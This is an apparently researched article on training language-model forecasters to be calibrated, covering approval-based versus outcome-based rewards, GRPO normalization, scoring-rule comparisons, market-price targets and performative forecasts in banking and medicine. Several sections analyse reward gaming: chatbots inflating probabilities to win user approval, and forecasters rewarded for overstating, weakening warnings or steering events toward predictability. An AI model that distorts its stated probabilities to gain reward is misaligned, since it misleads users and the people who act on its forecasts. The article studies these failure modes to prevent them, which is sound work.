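Having users rate a forecast after the outcome is known removes the reward for false optimism. Suppose the owner of a new café asks a chatbot how likely the café is to survive its first year, and the right answer is 30%. An owner who rates the answer immediately may well prefer to hear 90%. If such owners rate it a year later instead, 70% of their cafés will have closed, and a forecast of 90% will look badly wrong.

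However, if owners give credit in proportion to the probability the chatbot gave to what actually happened, it earns the most credit on average by forecasting 0%, not 30%. The chatbot would then exaggerate toward the likelier outcome instead of flattering owners.

Comparing answers in pairs makes this worse, because even perfectly informed raters then reward exaggeration. In the earlier example of a 70% chance of rain, suppose raters wait for the weather and then choose between "70%" and "90%" by Brier score. They pick "90%" whenever it rains and "70%" whenever it doesn't, so "90%" wins 70% of the comparisons. For the same reason, "100%" beats "90%" just as often. The reward model learns to score "90%" higher than "70%" by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

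The raters made no mistakes, but a comparison records only which answer was better, not by how much. "90%" has the worse Brier score on average because it loses much more on dry days than it gains on wet ones, and the reward model never receives those amounts. A developer could have raters compare records of a thousand forecasts instead of single answers, but calculating the scores and training on them directly would be simpler.

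Simulated outcomes raise a different problem. Someone can look up whether a television has 8K resolution, but not whether a café will survive. If 60% of such cafés survive in the simulation, even a proper scoring rule will train the chatbot to answer 60%, whatever the real survival rate is. The simulated outcome is then another model's forecast, with the weaknesses of any proxy score.

### Approval for the style, outcomes for the probability

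Users are good judges of some things, such as whether an explanation is clear or too long. A natural remedy is to train the wording of an answer on user approval and the probability it gives on outcomes.

Adding the two rewards together isn't enough. Suppose a forecaster with belief q earns the negative of its Brier score plus an approval bonus of a × p, where p is its stated probability. Its expected reward is

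−q(1 − q) − (p − q)² + ap,

which is highest at p = q + a/2. With a = 0.2, a forecaster that believes 70% should report 80%, because the exaggeration costs 0.01 in Brier score and gains 0.02 in approval. A smaller bonus reduces the exaggeration without removing it. Meta's chatbot had separate reward models for hearts, helpfulness and safety, but because it was trained on all three, it could still give up some helpfulness for more hearts.

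The approval bonus stops affecting the probability only if the reward model can't see it. Leng and colleagues tried a version of this. They deleted the chatbot's stated confidence before the reward model scored the answer, which gave a reward r. The final reward was

r + 2(r − m)(s − 0.5),

where m is a running average of past rewards and s is the deleted confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. If an answer's reward is one point above average, a confidence of 90% adds 0.8 and a confidence of 10% subtracts 0.8. If the reward is one point below average, the signs reverse. Tested on six sets of questions, chatbots trained this way had lower calibration error than chatbots trained in the usual way, with similar accuracy.

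This is encouraging evidence for separating the signals, but the replacement for approval was weak. The adjustment is linear in s, so, like absolute error, it is always largest at 0% or 100%. It also treats an above-average reward as a sign that the answer is right, even though that reward is a prediction of approval. A developer who has real outcomes can use the Brier score instead, and *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) finds that a reward of this type favors neither overconfidence nor underconfidence.

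Deleting the number may not be enough if the surrounding words imply it. If a response includes "you will almost certainly be fine", a reward model can still reward the reassurance after the 95% that followed is removed. The developer would need to remove those words too, or use a fixed rule to determine them from the probability.

User approval can also have an effect after training, when a company decides which version to release. Before the GPT-4o update, some testers thought the model seemed slightly off, but *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that OpenAI launched it because users in trials had rated it well. If a company trains ten forecasters purely on outcomes and releases the one that users like best, it may still choose the most overconfident one.

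## Training a model on realized outcomes

Outcomes can teach a model whether the chance of rain is 70% or 90%, which user ratings can't do. Developers replace the reward model with a proper scoring rule and train the forecaster on thousands of resolved questions. Waiting for new events to resolve would take months, so developers mostly use past events and hide everything published after the forecast date from the model.

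### One training step

In their comparison of five scoring rules, Turtel and colleagues give the example of training a model to forecast whether the Trump administration would suspend or end its 50% tariffs on Indian imports before 1 March 2026. The model receives news articles published by 15 January 2026. A second language model, which takes no part in the training and never sees the forecasts, reads later articles and records the outcome.

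1. The model writes several answers to the same question, typically between four and 16. Each contains some reasoning and ends with a probability. The answers differ because the model draws its words at random.
2. A program scores each probability against the outcome. With the Brier score, the reward is −(p − y)².
3. The program subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. The difference is called the answer's advantage.
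4. The training algorithm changes the model's parameters to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose the right forecast from the January news was 70%, and the model wrote four answers.

| Answer | Advantage if the tariffs end | Advantage if they stay | Average advantage at a 70% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | −0.235 | +0.365 | −0.055 |
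| 70% | +0.035 | +0.035 | +0.035 |
| 80% | +0.085 | −0.115 | +0.025 |
| 90% | +0.115 | −0.285 | −0.005 |

If the tariffs end, the training step reinforces the 90% answer most, and if they stay, it reinforces the 40% answer most. The right answer, 70%, is reinforced most only on average, over many questions with similar evidence. Subtracting the group's average score doesn't affect this, because it changes every score in the group by the same amount.

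The training update applies to every word of an answer, including the reasoning, so a bad argument also becomes more likely if its forecast happens to be close to the outcome.

Running this procedure now takes a few commands with *Forecasting with RL*, a recipe published by Thinking Machines, which rents out training software. The recipe trains a model on yes-or-no market questions with a Brier reward.

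### Keeping the outcome hidden

The event has to happen after the model's original training text ends, or the model may remember the outcome. This limits the supply of questions. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, list this shortage as one of three main difficulties of training on outcomes. Another is that outcomes are noisy and there are few similar events to average over. The third is that a model can often earn a good reward on a yes-or-no question without reasoning well.

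Outcomes can also reach the model through the training itself. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, showed their model each question only once, in date order, because repeating questions led to severe overfitting. On a second pass, the model had already learned from the outcomes. The order may matter less than the repetition, since Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, found no notable difference between training in date order and in random order.

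### Why dividing by the spread causes overconfidence

Most of these developers use a version of group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced for training models on mathematics. Standard GRPO adds an operation to step 3. After subtracting the average reward, it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards:

advantage = (r − mean) / (standard deviation + ε),

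where r is the answer's reward and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. This keeps the updates at a steady size. But Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, showed that it also makes forecasters overconfident.

This happens because rewards are more spread out after a surprise. In the tariff example, their standard deviation is 0.139 if the tariffs end and 0.239 if they stay. Dividing by these numbers shrinks the penalty for a confident miss more than the reward for a confident hit. For the 90% answer, the ratio of the loss on a miss to the gain on a hit falls from about 2.5 to 1.4. The average advantages of the four answers become −0.73, 0.22, 0.28 and 0.22, so training now favours 80% over 70%.

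In general, if an event has probability q, the expected advantage of an answer is approximately

q(r₁ − μ₁)/(σ₁ + ε) + (1 − q)(r₀ − μ₀)/(σ₀ + ε).

Here r₁ is the answer's reward if the event happens, and μ₁ and σ₁ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards in that case. r₀, μ₀ and σ₀ are the same quantities if the event doesn't happen. Without the denominators, the formula gives the true expected advantage. With them, the algorithm behaves as if the odds of the event were q/σ₁ to (1 − q)/σ₀. In the example, those odds are about 5 to 1.25, a probability of 80%.

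The error then grows with each update. Bereket and Leskovec suspected that this would happen with strictly proper rules in general, and for answers that lie close together it follows from the formulas that build a rule from a convex curve G. The slope of the score at p is (1 − p)G″(p) if the event happens and −pG″(p) if it doesn't, so the spread of the rewards is proportional to 1 − p in the first case and to p in the second. Each update therefore pulls the model towards the true odds multiplied by the odds of its current answers. If the model correctly answers 70%, the update pulls it towards 84%. At 84% the target moves to 93%, and at 93% to 97%.

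Bereket and Leskovec confirmed this in a simulation with 10,000 questions in 20 categories, each with its own true probability. The "model" only had to choose a whole percentage from 1% to 99% for each category, and the reward was the log score. With standard GRPO, it learned to give 99% to every category with a true probability above 50% and 1% to every category below that.

They then trained a language model with 4 billion parameters on real laboratory results to forecast whether turning down one gene in a cell would strongly affect a particular group of other genes.

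| | Calibration error, with division | Calibration error, without | Accuracy, with division | Accuracy, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated questions | 0.239 | 0.002 | 75% | 75% |
| Gene experiments | 0.292 | 0.036 | 67% | 68% |

Two other common algorithms that don't divide by the spread also produced well-calibrated models. The accuracy columns show how easily a developer could miss the problem: a model that turns every 70% into 99% is still on the right side of 50%. (The gene results come from a data set with equal numbers of strong and weak effects. Strong effects are much rarer in practice, so even the calibrated model would overstate their probability in an ordinary experiment.)

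The fault also appears with real-world questions. When Turtel, Franklin and colleagues trained a model with standard GRPO on questions from Polymarket, a prediction market, 39.3% of its forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0% or 100%. Without the division, the share was 7.9%, but some of that model's answers switched between English and Chinese or broke down into gibberish. Penalties for such text reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

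*ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for questions with more than two possible answers, the division can exaggerate the forecast, flatten it or move probability between answers, depending on the spread of rewards for each outcome. In the paper's runs, it exaggerated forecasts with both Brier and log rewards, and accuracy again hardly changed.

### Five scoring rules for the same model

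Without the division, every strictly proper rule rewards the same honest forecast on average. In August 2026, Turtel and colleagues tested whether the choice of rule still matters in practice. They trained five versions of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B on the same 7,076 questions about news events, changing only the reward, and tested each version on 965 other questions.

| Reward used in training | Brier score | Calibration error | Log score | Area under the curve |
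|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.186 | 0.110 | −0.559 | 0.725 |
| Log | 0.165 | 0.043 | −0.513 | 0.741 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 | −0.519 | 0.751 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 0.045 | −0.522 | 0.737 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 | −0.527 | 0.735 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 0.095 | −0.554 | 0.737 |

Training helped under every rule. Since 28.5% of the test events happened, a forecaster who always gave that base rate would get a Brier score of 0.204. Relative to this reference, the original model has a skill score of about 0.09 and the best trained models have about 0.19. Taking the median of five answers from the original model lowered its Brier score to 0.179 without any training.

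The rules differ in which mistakes they correct most strongly. For a mistake of a given size, a rule pushes the model towards the right answer in proportion to the weight the rule gives to decision thresholds near the model's answer. Beta(8,8) puts most of its weight around 50%, so its push near 20% is only about a twenty-third as strong as near 50%. Only 27% of the training events happened, so many of the right forecasts were low, which probably explains why Beta(8,8) improved calibration so little.

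The smaller differences in the table could easily be due to chance, because the main comparison used one training run per rule. Turtel and colleagues repeated the training with the log and Brier rewards three times each, using different random seeds. The average Brier scores were 0.1651 with the log reward and 0.1662 with the Brier reward, the reverse of their order in the table. The log reward still had the lower average calibration error, 0.043 against 0.066, although its worst run was less well calibrated than the best run with the Brier reward.

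Another difference between the two training methods was better supported. Turtel and colleagues used a statistical model of forecasting errors to estimate that Brier training made forecasts more informative, while log training made them less erratic. A buyer who acts on single forecasts might therefore prefer the log-trained model, while one who can average many forecasts might prefer the Brier-trained model. But these estimates come from one model and one set of questions.

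Three of the five researchers work for Lightning Rod Labs, which also supplied the software that generated the questions. The company has a commercial interest in the method, since its *Prediction Market Betting* advertises a forecasting model as beating much larger ones. This interest is a reason for some caution about how much training helps, but it gives the company no obvious reason to favour one scoring rule over another.

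The log reward may also be harder to use than these results suggest. Mantic, a company that builds AI forecasters, reports in *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* (2026) that training was more stable with the Brier score, perhaps because the penalty on a single question is at most 1.

### A single outcome or a smoother target

Levy tried to measure how much the noise in single outcomes slows learning, using school mathematics problems with answers between 25 and 75. One copy of a small language model earned more reward the closer it came to the right answer, much like a forecaster who is told the true probability afterwards. For another copy, Levy treated each right answer as a probability and replaced it with a weighted coin flip. If the answer was 70, the target was 100 with a 70% chance and 0 otherwise. A third copy earned reward only for writing its answers in the correct format.

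After 512 problems, the copy trained on correct answers got about 75% right. The copy trained on coin flips got 65%, slightly worse than the 67.5% for the copy given no information about the answers. In a separate test, Levy trained models on the outcomes of real forecasting questions, and the models ended up giving every question a probability of 50%.

These results exaggerate the problem, because Levy used standard GRPO. Its division by the spread pushes answers towards 0 and 100, away from every right answer in the mathematics test, so it could explain the poor result as easily as noise could. In a note added in October 2026, Levy regrets not removing the division and says that keeping it weakens the outcome-based results. Noise does slow training, but other researchers have since trained successful forecasters on a few thousand outcomes without the division.

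Levy had more success with market prices as targets, taken from the 512 most heavily traded Polymarket questions. On a log score that used the price in place of the outcome, the smallest model improved from −1.66 to −0.42. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model without this training, scored −0.62. Since Levy used prices in both training and testing, the result shows that the small model learned to predict prices, not that it would forecast actual events better than Claude. Larger models ended at similar scores, probably because all of them relied on the same short news summaries. One summary misreported what had happened to a ceasefire between Israel and Iran, and the model gave 100% to an event that the market priced at 0.6%.

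When similar situations recur often, a developer can use past frequencies instead of prices. Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026), in *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, trained a model to forecast the winners of American football games in progress. Rewarding each forecast by the game's final result failed because a single result was too noisy, and the updates corrupted the model's written reasoning.

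They replaced the result with the share of past games that teams had won from a similar position. For example, if teams with the same lead and time remaining had won 70% of their games, the target would be 70%. They also prevented the updates from changing the reasoning, either by having the model answer directly or by excluding the reasoning from the update. The 7-billion-parameter model became as well calibrated as the betting market when it answered directly.

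But the trained model's Brier score only matched that of a simple table of past win rates, and the market still scored slightly better because it had live information about the game. The training therefore taught the model to reproduce the table without improving on its accuracy, which is still useful if the model also has to explain its forecasts. The method also needs many comparable cases, which exist for football games but mostly not for wars or leadership elections.

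*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, describes the choice between outcomes and prices as a trade-off between variance and bias. Suppose a model trains on n comparable events that each have a 70% chance of happening. If it trains on the outcomes, it can at best learn their observed frequency, which on average makes its Brier score 0.21/n worse than the correct forecast's. If it trains on prices that are 5 percentage points too high, its score is 0.05² = 0.0025 worse, however many events it sees. Prices are therefore the better target for fewer than 84 events, and outcomes are better for more. If the prices are only 2 points too high, the threshold rises to 525 events.

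Training on a mixture of prices and outcomes can work better than training on either alone. With 84 events, a target halfway between the price and the outcome halves both the bias from the prices and the noise from the outcomes, which reduces the expected loss from 0.0025 to 0.00125. The proportions are hard to choose because a developer seldom knows how biased the prices are. Training only on prices also doesn't reward a model for learning information that the prices don't reflect.

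### How much outcome training has improved forecasts

The largest reported gain on yes-or-no questions comes from a model that forecast poorly before training. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) used the log score to train a 32-billion-parameter model on 5,120 questions that software had generated from news articles. They tested it on 293 questions that people had written for Metaculus. The table compares this result with those of the same company's other two studies.

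| Parameters in the model | Test questions | Brier score, before and after | Calibration error, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion | 1,265 from Polymarket | 0.215 → 0.190 | 0.089 → 0.062 |
| 32 billion | 293 from Metaculus | 0.247 → 0.179 | 0.218 → 0.104 |
| 120 billion (log reward) | 965 generated from news | 0.186 → 0.165 | 0.110 → 0.043 |

The 32-billion-parameter model scored 0.247 before training, barely better than answering 50% to every question. After training, it beat a model from the same family that had seven times as many parameters but hadn't received this training, which scored 0.211. The median of seven answers from the original model scored only 0.239, so combining repeated answers doesn't explain the improvement.

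The 14-billion-parameter model's final figures combine seven answers. They are better than those of o1, an older OpenAI model that scored 0.202, but much worse than those of the Polymarket prices, which scored 0.151. In a simulation, buying or selling one share on each question according to the model's forecasts still made a $52 profit, so the forecasts may have contained some information the prices lacked.

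Mantic compared its model with stronger rivals. It trained GPT-OSS-120B on about 10,000 questions and tested it on a Metaculus tournament from the second quarter of 2025. On the scale used, always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Training raised the model's score from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above Gemini 3 Pro, then one of Google's best models. The improvement is like raising the probability assigned to the actual outcome from 65% to 69%. Without Mantic's research notes on each question and its tools for building forecasts, the model gained only about 3 points.

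This test's training questions date from August 2024 to December 2025, so they cover the months of the tournament and the half-year after it. The test questions weren't in the training set, but the model may have learned about events in that period from notes on other questions. The Polymarket test in the table avoids this problem because every forecast in it came after the last training question had resolved.

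Small models can also improve when trained on few questions. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) reports training one on about 2,100 questions, after which it scored 0.254 against 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5 (lower is better), at about 5% of the cost. A gap of 0.002 on 265 test questions is too small to show which model is better, but a similar score at that cost is still useful. None of these comparisons includes the strongest models of late 2026.

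### Rewarding guesses as well as probabilities

Chandak and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model, OpenForecaster, on questions such as who would be the next prime minister of Ukraine. Unlike yes-or-no questions, these don't name a possible outcome, so the model had to think of the answer itself. Software generated about 52,000 of these questions from news articles. For each question, the model gave one answer and its confidence c that the answer was right.

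This version of the Brier score gives a reward of 1 − (1 − c)² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one, where c is the model's stated confidence. If an answer has probability a of being right, the expected reward is 2ac − c², which reaches its maximum of a² when c = a. The rule therefore encourages honest confidence, but it gives almost no reward for a good guess on a hard question. A name with a 10% chance of being right earns an expected reward of at most 0.01, while answering "Unknown" with zero confidence earns 0. After training on this reward alone, the model answered "Unknown" on about 40% of questions.

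Chandak and colleagues added a bonus of 1 for every right answer, which raises the expected reward for the 10% guess to 0.11. The share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%, and accuracy improved. The bonus depends only on whether the answer is right, so it doesn't distort the stated confidence.

On 302 new questions, OpenForecaster had a better Brier score than the untrained GPT-OSS-120B, a model about 15 times its size. It was less accurate than some of the larger models, so part of its advantage came from better calibration.

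### Several forecasts of the same event

Ye and colleagues trained a model, AlphaBet, to revise its forecasts as news arrived, using 1,028 events with about four forecast dates each. On each date, the model searched an archive containing only articles published by then, then divided 100% probability among the possible answers.

The training scores each dated forecast separately against the final outcome. If the answer to a yes-or-no question turns out to be yes after successive forecasts of 40%, 60% and 90%, their rewards are −0.36, −0.16 and −0.01. The algorithm doesn't penalize the early forecast for lacking later news, because it compares that forecast only with other answers to the same question on the same date.

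The Brier scores in the next table are sums of the squared errors for all possible answers, so they are higher than those for yes-or-no questions. FutureX is a separate set of forecasting questions.

| Model | Brier score on the main test | Brier score on FutureX |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.731 | 0.612 |
| Trained on one date per event | 0.668 | 0.540 |
| Trained on several dates | 0.626 | 0.528 |

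Training on several dates helped most with early forecasts. Compared with training on one date, it improved the Brier score by 0.072 for forecasts made more than two weeks before resolution, but by only 0.017 for those made in the last three days. But the extra dates don't provide extra outcomes, so if an unlikely event happens, it pushes the forecasts for all its dates in the same misleading direction.

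Ye and colleagues also tried giving the model a notebook that carried over from one date to the next. This didn't improve its forecasts, and the Brier score on the main test was 0.630. One likely reason is that the reward for each forecast applies only to the work done on that date, so writing a note that helps a later forecast isn't rewarded. Passing some of the later reward back to the step that wrote the note might fix this, but they leave it for future work.

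They also tested whether the model had become better at finding evidence or at turning evidence into probabilities, and found that most of the gain came from better probabilities. Other models' Brier scores improved by 0.011 to 0.016 when they forecast from articles the trained model had found instead of the original model's. When the original and trained models read the same articles, the trained model's Brier score was better by about 0.06.

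### Whether calibration carries over

Calibration gains from training carry over to some kinds of question the model wasn't trained on. The model in *Future-as-Label* was trained on software-generated questions, and its forecasts also improved on questions written by people. *Do Your Own Research* found calibration gains of 30 to 40% in every combination of training and test conditions it tried, with and without a market price shown.

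OpenForecaster also became better calibrated on questions that aren't about the future, taken from three standard tests of factual knowledge and reasoning, including graduate-level science. A developer could use this improved calibration to reduce false statements, for example by having the model say it doesn't know whenever its confidence is below 10%.

The format of the questions seems to matter more than the subject. Training OpenForecaster only on questions where it had to name the answer didn't improve its forecasts on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, so Chandak and colleagues added about 2,000 yes-or-no questions to the training. Ye and colleagues trained their own base model with the OpenForecaster method, then let it search for evidence. On their main test, the trained model's Brier score was 0.765, worse than the base model's 0.731. The trained model had been given articles in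 advance during training, and it searched less than the base model.

Consistency between answers improved overall, but not on every check. *OpenForecaster*, the researchers' shorter account of the project, reports results on questions about 2025 to 2028. Violations shrank by 75% on a check of the probability that two events both happen, but grew by 46% on the check that the probabilities of an event and its negation add up to 100%. The overall improvement in consistency is given as 44% in the paper and 15% in the shorter account.

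Some of the improvement may depend on how often events happen in the training questions. In the comparison of five scoring rules, more of the estimated gain came from correcting the general level of the forecasts than from adding information, and the trained models gave many more low probabilities. Giving more low probabilities helps when about 28% of events happen, as in that test, but it could hurt a user whose questions concern events that usually happen, such as scheduled meetings.

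The training questions also resolve quickly. Deadlines were 7 to 90 days in the comparison of five rules and ranged from days to several weeks in *Future-as-Label*. A model trained on such questions can learn that dramatic changes rarely happen within three months, and then give probabilities that are much too low for questions about the next fourteen years.

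## When the forecast changes the outcome

A strictly proper scoring rule rewards honesty only if the forecast has no effect on the event. Rain forecasts meet this condition because they don't change whether it rains. But a forecast that a bank will fail may frighten its customers into withdrawing their money, and a forecast that a patient will die may persuade doctors to stop treatment. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) gives the example of a bank that refuses a loan because it expects the applicant to go bankrupt, which can make bankruptcy more likely.

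A forecast is performative if it changes the probability of the event it predicts. Let f(p) be the event's true probability after the forecaster states p. The forecast is accurate if f(p) = p, that is, if p is a fixed point of f.

### A bank run with three accurate forecasts

Oesterheld and colleagues imagine a newspaper whose AI system publishes the probability of a run on a certain bank. Readers see the forecast before they decide whether to withdraw their money, and the true probability of a run becomes

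f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The forecast equals the true chance only when the newspaper prints 10%, 60% or 90%, because one of the brackets is then zero. Printing 30%, for example, makes the true chance 24.6%, and printing 75% makes it 77.2%.

The expected Brier score is 0.09 whether the system states 10% or 90%, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer 10%, even though a run would hurt the bank's customers. The system gets its best expected score, 0.054, by stating 100%, which raises the true chance of a run to 94.6%. Among forecasts that keep a run unlikely, the best-scoring is about 3%, which makes the true chance about 8% and the expected score 0.078.

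Sometimes no forecast is accurate. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a simplified example about Covid-19. Policymakers impose social distancing whenever the forecast chance of many cases is above 50%. Distancing always prevents those cases, and without it they always occur. Any forecast above 50% is therefore too high, and any other forecast is too low. This can happen only if f jumps, because the graph of a continuous f must meet the line y = p in at least one fixed point.

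### How influence distorts the Brier score

The next table compares two events for which 70% is the only accurate forecast. The forecast has twice as much influence on the second event as on the first.

| | Weaker influence | Stronger influence |
|---|---|---|
| True chance when the forecaster states p | 0.56 + 0.2p | 0.42 + 0.4p |
| Accurate forecast | 70% | 70% |
| Expected Brier score of the accurate forecast | 0.210 | 0.210 |
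| Forecast with the best expected score | 76.7% | 100% |
| True chance after that forecast | 71.3% | 82% |
| Expected Brier score of that forecast | 0.207 | 0.180 |

The expected Brier score is still q(1 − q) + (p − q)², where p is the forecast and q is the true probability, but the uncertainty term q(1 − q) also depends on the forecast. Stating 76.7% instead of 70% adds 0.0028 to the error term (p − q)², but it makes the event slightly more predictable, which lowers the uncertainty term by 0.0055.

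A proper scoring rule can therefore reward a forecaster both for overstating a probability and for making the event closer to certain. If the event is unlikely, the rule can instead reward understating the probability and making the event less likely. For example, when the accurate forecast is 30% and the forecaster has the weaker influence in the table, a report of about 23% earns the highest expected score.

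The distortion changes direction when a forecast makes the event less likely, as a warning often does. Suppose the true chance of a flood in a town is 0.84 − 0.2p, because people do more to prevent the flood when the forecast p is higher. The accurate forecast is again 70%, but the report with the best expected score is about 67%. A forecaster can therefore improve its expected score by weakening its warning a little, because people then prevent fewer floods.

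### What other scoring rules can and cannot fix

The problem also arises with other scoring rules. Near a fixed point, the penalty for a misreport grows with the square of the error, while the resulting change in the event's probability is proportional to the error. For a small enough misreport, the gain from making the event easier to predict therefore exceeds the penalty. The exceptions are points where the forecast has no influence on the event, or where the curve G, the expected score of an honest forecaster, is flat, as it is at 50% for the Brier score.

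Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if f is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, then with probability 1 no report strictly between 0 and 100% is both accurate and optimal. They also show that every strictly proper scoring rule can fail in this way even when the forecast influences the outcome so weakly that f has only one fixed point.

They then limit how wrong the best report can be. With two outcomes, the limit is

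|p − f(p)| ≤ |f′(p)| × |G′(p)| / G″(p),

where f′(p) measures how strongly the forecast affects the event. For the Brier score, the right-hand side is |f′(p)| × |p − 0.5|. In the weaker example above, that is 0.2 × 0.267, or 5.3 percentage points, which is exactly the gap between 76.7% and 71.3%. The error can never exceed half of the largest |f′(p)|. A chatbot whose forecast barely affects an event, with f′(p) = 0.01, would gain nothing from being wrong by more than half a point. The distortion matters when many people act on the same forecast, or when one person with a great deal of control over the event does.

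The scorer can shrink this error by choosing a rule whose curve has a small slope G′ compared with its curvature G″. With G(p) = e^(Kp), the ratio G′/G″ is 1/K, so a large enough K makes the error as small as the scorer likes. To keep the error within 1 point when f′(p) = 0.4, K must be at least 40.

This repair penalises errors very unevenly. With K = 40, a small misreport lowers the expected score about 900 times as much when the true chance is 67% as when it is 50%. Training on such a score would do little to teach a model the difference between 45% and 55%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that any rule that guarantees small errors for two outcomes has this fault. The rule also still favours some fixed points over others. In the bank example, it would favour the 90% forecast and its mirror image would favour the 10% forecast, so the scorer has to decide which outcome to encourage.

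When a question has three or more possible outcomes, as in an election with three candidates, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small. If the forecast's influence is weak, the smallest error that any rule can guarantee is at least proportional to the strength of that influence. In simulations with five outcomes and randomly chosen influence, the best report under the Brier score differed from the true probabilities by an average distance of 0.10, which would matter to most users.

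A developer can avoid this incentive by not training the model to account for its influence. Suppose the developer records how often events happened after the current model's forecasts, trains a new model to match those frequencies, and repeats. In the weaker example, a model that starts at 50% moves to 66%, then 69.2%, then 69.8%, and approaches 70%. In the bank example, a model that starts at 55% falls to 10%, and one that starts at 65% rises to 90%. The process finds an accurate forecast, but which one depends on the starting forecast. That seems safer than a system that picks the most predictable future, though it doesn't protect the bank's customers if the first forecast was too low.

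### Forecasts that decide who gets treated

In medicine, a model often influences the outcome through a treatment decision. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because of its side effects. The hospital decides to treat only patients whom a model expects to live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours have worse prospects, so they are not treated, even though their tumours respond better to radiotherapy and they are the ones who would benefit.

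The table gives invented figures for this case and for a model that decides who gets a drug to prevent heart attacks. Each hospital has two groups of 100 patients, and the new model changes treatment for only one group.

| | Radiotherapy | Heart drug |
|---|---|---|
| Event that the model forecasts | Surviving six months | Having a heart attack |
| Patients treated before the model | Everyone | No one |
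| Patients treated with the model | Those with a forecast above 50% | Those with a forecast above 20% |
| Forecast for the group whose treatment changes | 40% | 30% |
| Frequency in that group afterwards | 20% | 12% |
| Forecast and frequency in the other group | 70% | 10% |
| Area under the curve, before and after | 0.65 → 0.75 | 0.66 → 0.53 |
| Brier score, before and after | 0.225 → 0.205 | 0.150 → 0.114 |

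Using the radiotherapy model causes 20 more patients to die within six months, yet its discrimination improves because the two groups now differ more. The heart model prevents 18 heart attacks, but its discrimination falls almost to chance. The Brier score improves in both cases, so it doesn't reveal the harm either. A hospital that chose models by their discrimination would wrongly keep the radiotherapy model and withdraw the heart model.

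Under simplifying assumptions, a hospital can still work out which kind of model it has. Van Amsterdam and colleagues assume that doctors previously treated everyone or no one, and that the model divides patients into two groups. Only one group's treatment then changes. If doctors used to treat everyone, and the gap in survival between the groups widens after they stop treating the group with poor prospects, that group must be doing worse. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend this reasoning only for checking a model that a hospital has already deployed without a proper trial.

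By contrast, the model in both examples was perfectly calibrated before the hospital used it and miscalibrated afterwards. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model can stay calibrated only if it changes nobody's treatment, or changes treatment only for patients on whom the treatment has no effect. A useful model should therefore lose some calibration, but a harmful one does too, so the hospital has to check how patients are doing to tell which it has.

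The usual response to poor calibration is to retrain the model. The new radiotherapy model forecasts 20% for fast-growing tumours. Doctors continue to withhold treatment, 20% of the patients survive, and the Brier score improves again, to 0.185. Further retraining would leave the forecast at 20%, and nothing in the new record shows that 40% could have survived with treatment. The new heart model forecasts 12%, which is below the threshold, so doctors stop giving the drug and the rate of heart attacks returns to 30%. Further retraining keeps switching the forecast between 30% and 12%, because under this policy no forecast for the group is accurate.

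*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a similar risk with ECMO, a scarce and risky treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to a patient's blood outside the body. If a hospital offers ECMO only to patients whom a model gives at least a 10% chance of survival, it may exclude people who have had stem-cell transplants. Their survival may then get worse without ECMO, which would appear to justify excluding them. If the technology later improves enough to save them, the hospital won't find out because it no longer offers them the treatment.

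A forecast can also fulfil itself without changing whether a patient dies. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes forecasts that lead to the death of a patient who would have survived from forecasts that only change how an inevitable death happens. After doctors withdraw treatment, the two cases look the same because the outcome under treatment is missing from the record, like the results of biopsies that doctors never order.

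### Forecasting the result of each decision

For the group at high risk of a heart attack, a more useful forecast would be "30% without the drug and 12% with it". This stays accurate whatever the doctors decide, and it shows them who benefits. In the radiotherapy case, the forecasts would be 40% with treatment and 20% without it for fast-growing tumours, but 70% either way for slow-growing ones. In the Covid-19 example, an accurate forecast of this kind would be many cases without social distancing and few with it.

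Boeken and colleagues show that such conditional forecasts work when the forecast affects the outcome only through the decision and nothing else affects both the decision and the outcome. If a scorer knows which variables affect which, but not how strongly, these two conditions are necessary and sufficient to guarantee an accurate forecast.

Both conditions are hard to meet. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, gives the example of a professor who asks how much they would enjoy lunch at each nearby restaurant. If the forecasts don't specify the meal, a low forecast can still come true by leading the professor to order something cheap. Alexander illustrates the other condition with the question of whether the economy will be bad if the Democrats win an election. A bad economy may be the reason they win, so the conditional forecast can be correct without showing what effect voting for them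 has. Researchers who talked to Alexander in November 2026 thought that AI systems were still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions of any kind.

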